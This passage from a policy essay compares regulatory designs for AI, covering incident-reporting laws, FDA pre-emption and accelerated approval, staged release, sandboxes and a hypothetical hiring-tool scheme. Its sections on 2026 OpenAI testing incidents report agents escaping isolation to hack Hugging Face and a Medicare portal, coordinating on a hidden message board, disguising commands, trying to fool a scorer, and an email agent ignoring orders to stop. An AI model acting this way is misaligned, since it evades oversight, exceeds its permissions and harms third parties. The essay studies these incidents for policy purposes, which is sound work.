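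California's law is much narrower. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Reports go to the state's emergency services office and stay confidential. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

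These duties should produce better evidence about serious accidents than newspapers do. They will produce little evidence about small harms spread over many people, because such harms fall below most of the reporting thresholds. They also do not require companies to report how often people use a system, so researchers will still be unable to calculate incident rates. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, which would at least allow comparisons between countries.

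### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. The isolation failed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

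OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They were trying to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

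They gained nothing by it. The agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain.

A veto at the point of release would have come too late, because the harm happened during testing and the main model was never going to be released. Stricter review could make such accidents more common, because finding out whether a model passes the US government's threshold requires running dangerous hacking tests.

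OpenAI had the power to stop the tests. An internal team noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed testing. The agents had a new board by 8 July and began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July.

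OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. So the power to block was useless without information another team already had. An outside regulator would have known even less, unless the company had to report warning signs as well as injuries.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after a separate alarm about its own systems, and announced it the next day. It then locked away the research model, delayed some training and promised stronger isolation and monitoring. Axios reports that in August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company and other states told it to preserve documents. California sued in November.

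The investigation was more independent than what the public usually gets, but it had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, examined only about a week of activity, and needed AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used free computing credits worth about $400,000. They acknowledge considering whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but say they stand by their conclusions.

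It is unclear whether California's reporting law would have covered the break-in. Nobody died or was injured, so only the fourth category could apply. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which appears to be deception of the developer. The test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception. But a company could argue that the deception did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe.

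### The Australian Medicare portal

A smaller break-in took much longer to come to light. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent running without the public models' usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patients' records.

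Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government gave to parliament.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
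| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |

The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

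If Australia had a fifteen-day reporting deadline like the EU's, and if it covered a breach this small, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, which would have cut the twelve-week delay by only two weeks. Most of the delay came before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, and a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it no reason to look sooner. OpenAI found this one only by going back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

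Under the MIT scheme's definition of deployment, both break-ins belong in the 2% of incidents that happen beforehand. The true share is probably higher, because only the developer can see most of what happens in a test, whereas any pedestrian can see a driverless car mount the pavement. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the tests in which it lost control of agents. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

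### Nine incidents compared

The table below lists answers to the same three questions for nine incidents, including at least one for each of the eight kinds of failure. The answers in the second and third columns are the author's judgements. The author also chose the cases, so the number of rows that favour one design has no statistical meaning.

| Incident and kind of failure | Could tests known at the time have shown it? | Could anyone have blocked it? | What followed, and how soon |
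|---|---|---|---|
| A US health program used past costs to measure need, so Black patients had to be sicker to get extra help (testable defect) | Yes, by comparing scores with patients' health | Only the organisations that bought it | Researchers exposed it in 2019, using scores from 2013 to 2015, and the maker worked on a fix |
| An OpenClaw agent tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails and ignored orders to stop, 2026 (appears only in use) | Probably not; it had worked on a small test inbox | Only the user | She shut it down herself the same day |
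| An update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, 2025 (later change) | Partly; some testers felt something was off | Only OpenAI | OpenAI removed the update within about four days |
| Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a false face match, 2020 (error in a single decision) | They could show an error rate, but not this error | The city | Prosecutors dropped the case in about two weeks; the city paid $300,000 after more than four years |
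| Rent-setting software from RealPage allegedly helped landlords raise rents together (small harms, many people) | Yes, by checking what data it used | Antitrust officials, indirectly | The US government sued in 2024 and settled in 2025 |
| Google's phone alerts underestimated the Turkish earthquake of February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions (irreversible harm) | Perhaps, by replaying data from strong earthquakes | Only Google | Google later changed its method and published an analysis in 2025 |
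| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 2026 (harm during testing) | Yes; warning signs appeared weeks earlier | Only OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests eight days after the attack started |
| An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, 2026 (harm during testing) | Perhaps | Only OpenAI | OpenAI told the agency after 83 days |
| Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT, 2023 (possible false refusal) | No test measures what users lose | The regulator did | It lifted the block after about four weeks, once OpenAI had added privacy information and an age check |

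In most of the eight harmful cases, a test or an early warning could have revealed at least part of the problem, but usually no outsider had the power to act on it. In six cases, only the maker, a buyer or a user could have refused to go ahead. In the other two, outsiders let the technology proceed. One of these was RealPage, whose 2017 purchase of a competing program was examined and allowed by US antitrust officials. They were reviewing a merger, not approving software, so this counts as a power to block only in a loose sense.

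Remedies were quickest where the fault was obvious and the person who noticed it could switch the system off, as with the email agent and the flattering chatbot. Correction took years where victims could not see the fault, as with the health scores and the rents. Robert Williams's case falls in between, because he knew at once that the police had the wrong man but needed years in court to make them change their rules.

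The earthquake row is the most open to dispute. Better warnings might have saved some of the tens of thousands of people who died, but if a regulator had blocked Google's alerts, nobody would have received a warning from them. A veto would have helped only if it had made Google improve the system first. This case also shows how rough the records are, because the AI Incident Database dates it to 3 February 2023, three days before the earthquake.

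The row on Hugging Face depends heavily on hindsight. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but its staff saw those signals among many other alerts. Hindsight also affects the answer for the health program, where the decisive test was simple once somebody had thought of it. Even experts who read identical reports agree only modestly on how serious an incident was, and judging what a test would have found is more speculative. A second person filling in this table would probably change several answers.

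Older cases may also make testing look better than it now is. The health program did not detect that anyone was testing it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were reasoning about the test throughout.

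METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents routinely. According to The Decoder, they would determine which safeguards were active, whether training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Their findings would replace some of the guesses in the second column with evidence, at least for incidents that companies disclose.

The Italian case is the hardest to judge, and no incident database has a category for it. The regulator had reasons for the block, including a recent leak of users' data and the lack of any age check, and it obtained changes. Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, first found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. In their later analysis of many more programmers, the less experienced ones briefly did more and better work without ChatGPT. When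 estimates of the effect of losing a popular product for a month differ this much, researchers have little hope of measuring the loss from products that were never released.

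## Designs that join prior review to later correction

Review before release can make a later claim easier or harder to bring. In the EU, a product's breach of a safety rule will help an injured person prove a defect. In the United States, a regulator's approval sometimes bars a claim altogether.

### When approval closes the courts

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's artery. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued the maker, Medtronic, under New York law. But the FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review for devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2008) held 8–1 that this approval barred the claims. The federal device law of 1976 overrides state safety requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them, and the Court thought a verdict for the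 Riegels would impose such a requirement.

A year later a musician, Diana Levine, won a similar case over a drug. Clinic staff had injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, by a risky method called IV push, and she developed gangrene and lost her forearm. A jury found that a proper warning on the label would have prevented the injury. The maker, Wyeth, replied that the FDA had approved the label. In *Wyeth v Levine*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. Federal drug law has no pre-emption clause like the one for devices, and the Court reasoned that a manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times, according to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group.

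A patient's right to sue depended on the wording of two statutes, not on how carefully the FDA had reviewed the product. Drug approval usually requires more evidence than device approval, yet it gave the maker less protection from lawsuits.

Makers of 510(k) devices usually get less protection too. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue after her pacemaker failed, although the FDA had cleared part of it through 510(k). That review tests for equivalence to an older device, not for safety as such. In 1999 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the average review at 20 hours. A state claim can still fail if it conflicts with a specific federal rule for that kind of device. But hardly any AI devices have gone through premarket approval, so *Riegel* protects few makers of medical AI.

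Suppose a program with premarket approval misses tumours in women with dense breast tissue because its maker tested it on too few such women. A patient whose cancer it missed generally cannot argue that the maker should have designed or tested it better. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, she loses claims for strict liability, breach of implied warranty and several kinds of negligence, to the extent that they would require more of the maker than the FDA did. She can still sue if the maker violated the FDA's conditions, but she would first have to discover the violation. If the FDA forgot to ask about dense tissue, nobody holds the company responsible for the gap in testing.

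Under pre-emption, weaker review leaves more injured people without a claim. If 10 devices in 100 are faulty and reviewers catch eight, people harmed by the other two have no claim, but if reviewers catch only two, the same is true for people harmed by the other eight. A quick check combined with legal immunity would be worse for patients than if the review were strict or the immunity were removed.

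### The argument for a shield

Companies object that they must pay for trials and wait for approval, and then pay damages if a jury decides the regulator was wrong. The Court's majority in *Riegel* worried that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device helped. Opponents of pre-emption reply that the threat of damages makes companies disclose dangers and withdraw harmful products sooner, an argument that Henry and colleagues also record.

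Liability has driven useful products off the market. Henry and colleagues cite evidence that it led to the withdrawal of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, in 1983, and of several vaccines in the 1980s and 1990s. Later research found no good evidence that Bendectin caused birth defects, and the same combination of ingredients returned to the American market in 2013.

Under a 1986 law, a federal fund compensates people for certain vaccine injuries without proof of fault, and they must apply to it before they can sue a manufacturer. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. This is better than simply closing the courts, because it gives manufacturers some protection while still compensating some injured people. The law also fits Henry and colleagues' finding that pre-emption makes sense only for products with large benefits to third parties, which vaccines have and hiring software mostly doesn't.

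### Four ways to combine the designs

Besides giving a final yes or no, a regulator can allow a product's release on the condition that its maker keeps producing evidence.

| Design | What triggers permission | Evidence owed | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional approval | Early signs that the product works | A further study by a set date | Withdrawal or automatic expiry |
| Predetermined change control plan | Clearance of the product and its planned updates | Test results for each update | A new application for any update outside the plan |
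| Staged release | Acceptable results in a small group | Results from each larger group | No expansion, or a return to fewer users |
| Regulatory sandbox | A plan agreed with the regulator | Reports during and after the trial | An end to the trial |

Conditional approval has by far the longest record, though it comes from cancer drugs and not from software.

### Three decades of cancer drugs

Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases. A company can start selling a drug on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, but must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw approval for that use of the drug.

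The newest study, *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026), counts 230 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs up to August 2025, 31 of which had been withdrawn. It gives full outcomes only for the 161 that relied on single-arm trials, which have no comparison group. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) and *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) have broader samples and help to cover the rest.

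| Study | Approvals covered | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 161, from 1992 to August 2025 | 44% | 14% | 42% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, from 1992 to 2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, from 2012 to 2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% |

Du's conversion rate is much lower than Tibau's, partly because Du's sample includes recent approvals whose trials are still running. Among approvals with a final outcome, 76% in Du's study and 77% in Tibau's became full approvals.

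Full approval is also weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds. Of the 51 approvals in Naci's study that the FDA converted, only 25 had evidence that patients lived longer. Trials had found no such gain for 15, and the effect on survival was unknown for the other 11. The FDA had often accepted another indirect measure, such as the time before a tumour grew again. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) similarly reports that of 46 cancer drugs approved from 2013 to 2017, 63% reached full approval but only 43% showed a clinical benefit.

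Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave about 179,000 Medicare patients a total of 76,000 extra years of life, at an additional cost of $20.1 billion. Of the 90 drug uses, three for melanoma and lung cancer produced 68% of the gain, almost half produced none, and four seem to have shortened lives. The regulator couldn't know in advance that waiting for complete evidence would have been a terrible policy for people with melanoma but a fairly good one for most people with breast cancer, who gained very little for $7.4 billion.

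### A date and a credible power to withdraw

The delays are more troubling because they were longest for the worst drugs. In Tibau's study, drugs that turned out to lengthen life took a median of 2.2 years to reach full approval, while other drugs that reached it took 3.7. In Du's study, withdrawal took five years on average and ten in one case. Of the 67 approvals still pending, 18 had passed the deadline for their trials.

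A company with a promising drug wants its trial finished quickly, but one that expects bad results earns money every month the trial runs late. If the product brings in $2 million a month, a fine of $100,000 a month for a late study won't make the company finish sooner.

Starting the confirmatory trial early helps shorten the wait for full approval. The median wait was 2.8 years when the trial was already running at accelerated approval and 5.6 years when it wasn't, though some of that difference probably reflects better drugs or better-organised companies. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a trial be under way before approval. The agency can also set enrolment targets and a completion date, and companies must report progress about every 180 days, according to RAPS, a professional body for people in drug and device regulation. The completion dates can be generous. *Ongoing*,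 the FDA's list of unconfirmed cancer approvals, shows a date of July 2031 for the brain tumour drug Modeyso, six years after its approval.

Someone then has to enforce the date. Companies gave up most of the withdrawn cancer approvals themselves. By February 2024, the FDA had forced the withdrawal of only three accelerated approvals (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024, *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*). One was for Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, which the FDA took more than four times as long to withdraw as to approve (AgencyIQ, *Accelerated Removal*).

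The third was Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug and the first test of a faster procedure from the 2022 law. The FDA approved it in February 2021 and warned in July 2021 that patients in the confirmatory trial were dying sooner. Advisers voted 14 to 2 against the drug about a year later. The FDA made the withdrawal final in February 2024, and by then the company was apparently no longer selling the drug in the United States (Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA revokes approval of cancer drug Pepaxto*). The FDA refused to leave it on the market while the company ran another study. Even this quicker process took more than 60 meetings, according to Citeline's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*.

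A promise of later evidence is therefore worth little without a date and a regulator that companies believe will act on it. Lee and colleagues suggest a clearance for AI devices that lapses unless confirming data arrive, which deals with both problems. Pepaxto stayed approved until the FDA acted, but a lapsing clearance would end automatically if the maker didn't supply the data, so the maker would lose sales by delaying. Hospitals could lose a good tool because a study runs a month late. One short extension, open only to makers that have already enrolled most of their patients, would reduce that risk.

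The conditional route also has to be hard to avoid. Critics quoted in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* complain that the FDA sometimes grants full approval straight away based on indirect measures of benefit. The maker then does not have to run a confirmatory trial.

### Updates cleared in advance

Conditional approval is designed for products that stay the same while the evidence arrives. Drugs do, but the maker of a program that reads medical scans may want to retrain it several times a year, and a new FDA application each time could take months. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve planned updates together with the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the updates, the tests each must pass, and what could go wrong. The maker can then release any update that stays within the plan and passes its tests.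 An update outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and selling the updated device without one is illegal.

If a plan lets each update find up to one percentage point fewer tumours than the version before, a program that starts by finding 90% of tumours could fall to 80% after ten updates that all passed. Comparing each update with the version that the FDA reviewed would prevent this. The maker also needs fresh test scans. If it tries 20 retrained versions on the same 300 scans and releases the best one, part of the measured improvement will be luck.

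In *Comments from Researchers from Boston University and the University of Chicago*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2023) call for change control plans for AI products in general. Developers would have to show after every change that the whole system still meets its published specification, and outsiders could test that claim. For a hiring tool, this would be a much stronger check than the EU AI Act provides, since the Act lets the provider assess its own planned changes.

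### Growing groups of users

Staged release limits how many people a hidden fault can affect. California requires it for driverless cars. A company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to open the service to the public. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages during 2019, but it decided the timing itself. The preview of GPT-5.6 also began with a small group, without published criteria for when everyone else could use the model.

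The size of the first group matters more than people tend to assume. Suppose a system has a fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000.

| Users in the first group | Expected number harmed | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Nearly 100% |

Starting with 30,000 users would very probably expose the fault after about three injuries instead of 100. Starting with 1,000 would probably expose nothing, so a company that expanded after a month without reported injuries would have learned very little. Even a release to 30,000 users exposes the fault only if people recognise the harm. If one case in ten gets reported, the chance of any report from that group drops to 26%.

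The early users also have to resemble the later ones. Use by security experts at large companies will not show how a model treats lonely teenagers. And the developer has to be able to withdraw the model, so the method doesn't work for downloadable weights.

### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which the regulator relaxes some rules or promises not to punish honest mistakes. Under the EU AI Act, a company agrees on a plan with a national authority and receives a report at the end, which can speed up its conformity assessment. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined under the Act for what happens in the trial. The authority can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce. The company also remains liable for harm to other people, so victims keep their claims, which makes this arrangement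 much better for them than the one in *Riegel*.

Utah has combined a sandbox with stages. In January 2026 it announced a trial in which AI from the start-up Doctronic would renew common prescriptions without a doctor, once doctors had checked the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. This is a sensible start, but 250 is a small sample. Even if all 250 were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals. Some of those mistakes would be harmless, but no one could tell how many from the first 250 renewals.

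There is little evidence that sandboxes make products safer. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms in the British financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital after entering it. Investors evidently like the arrangement, but the amount of capital a firm raises doesn't measure how safe its products are for customers.

### An illustration: the hiring tool

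The following design for a tool like Workday's is an illustration. No law works this way, and the figures are invented except for one borrowed threshold.

Before use, the vendor gives its test results to a public equality body that represents applicants, and to the employer's works council if there is one. The tests include pairs of made-up applications that differ in only one detail, such as a gap in employment. The tool can go into use unless the equality body objects, with reasons, within 60 days. If it objects, a conciliation board with an independent chair has 30 days to approve the tool, refuse it or set conditions. The works council keeps its existing rights. A few large employers use the tool first, and others can adopt it only after it has ranked 10,000 applications.

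Monitoring needs data that hiring systems often lack, so applicants would give their year of birth on a separate form withheld from the recruiters and the ranking model. Suppose the tool shortlists 600 of 6,000 applicants under 40, or 10%, and 300 of 4,000 applicants aged 40 or over, or 7.5%. The older group's rate is then 75% of the younger group's.

If that figure falls below 80% and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the vendor must switch off the ranking within two working days, without waiting for an order. The 80% threshold comes from a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978 for race and sex. Chance alone could easily produce a gap this size among 200 applications, but would do so less than once in 10,000 tries among 10,000 applications, so the vendor has to pool results from all its customers.

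Suspending the tool could be a mistake if the older applicants were less qualified for these jobs. To check, recruiters reread a random sample of applications without seeing ages or rankings, and the tool is reinstated if qualifications explain the gap. Recruiters might also have shortlisted older applicants at a lower rate than the tool did. If their rate for older applicants was only 65% of their rate for younger ones, switching off the tool would hurt the people the rule is meant to protect, so it stays on and the vendor has three months to fix it. Either way, permission expires after two years unless the vendor has published its results, and every update must pass the original tests.

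The vendor pays for the monitoring through a fee of five cents per application, which raises $500,000 on ten million applications. At the younger group's rate, 400 older applicants would have made the shortlist instead of 300, so the vendor also owes compensation for 100 lost places. If each place is worth $2,000, it owes $200,000. Nobody can tell which 100 people lost out, so each of the 3,700 older applicants who missed the shortlist gets about $54. The employer reimburses the vendor if its own settings caused the gap. Compulsory insurance pays the compensation if the vendor goes bankrupt. Approval gives the vendor no immunity, so an applicant who can prove a larger loss can still sue for the rest.

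This design would miss a lot of discrimination. Few applicants disclose a disability, so detecting bias against disabled applicants would depend mostly on the paired applications, which only catch what somebody thought to test. A vendor could also tune its tool to stay at 81%, just high enough to avoid suspension. Compensation should therefore be due for any gap that chance and qualifications can't explain, even one too small to suspend the tool.
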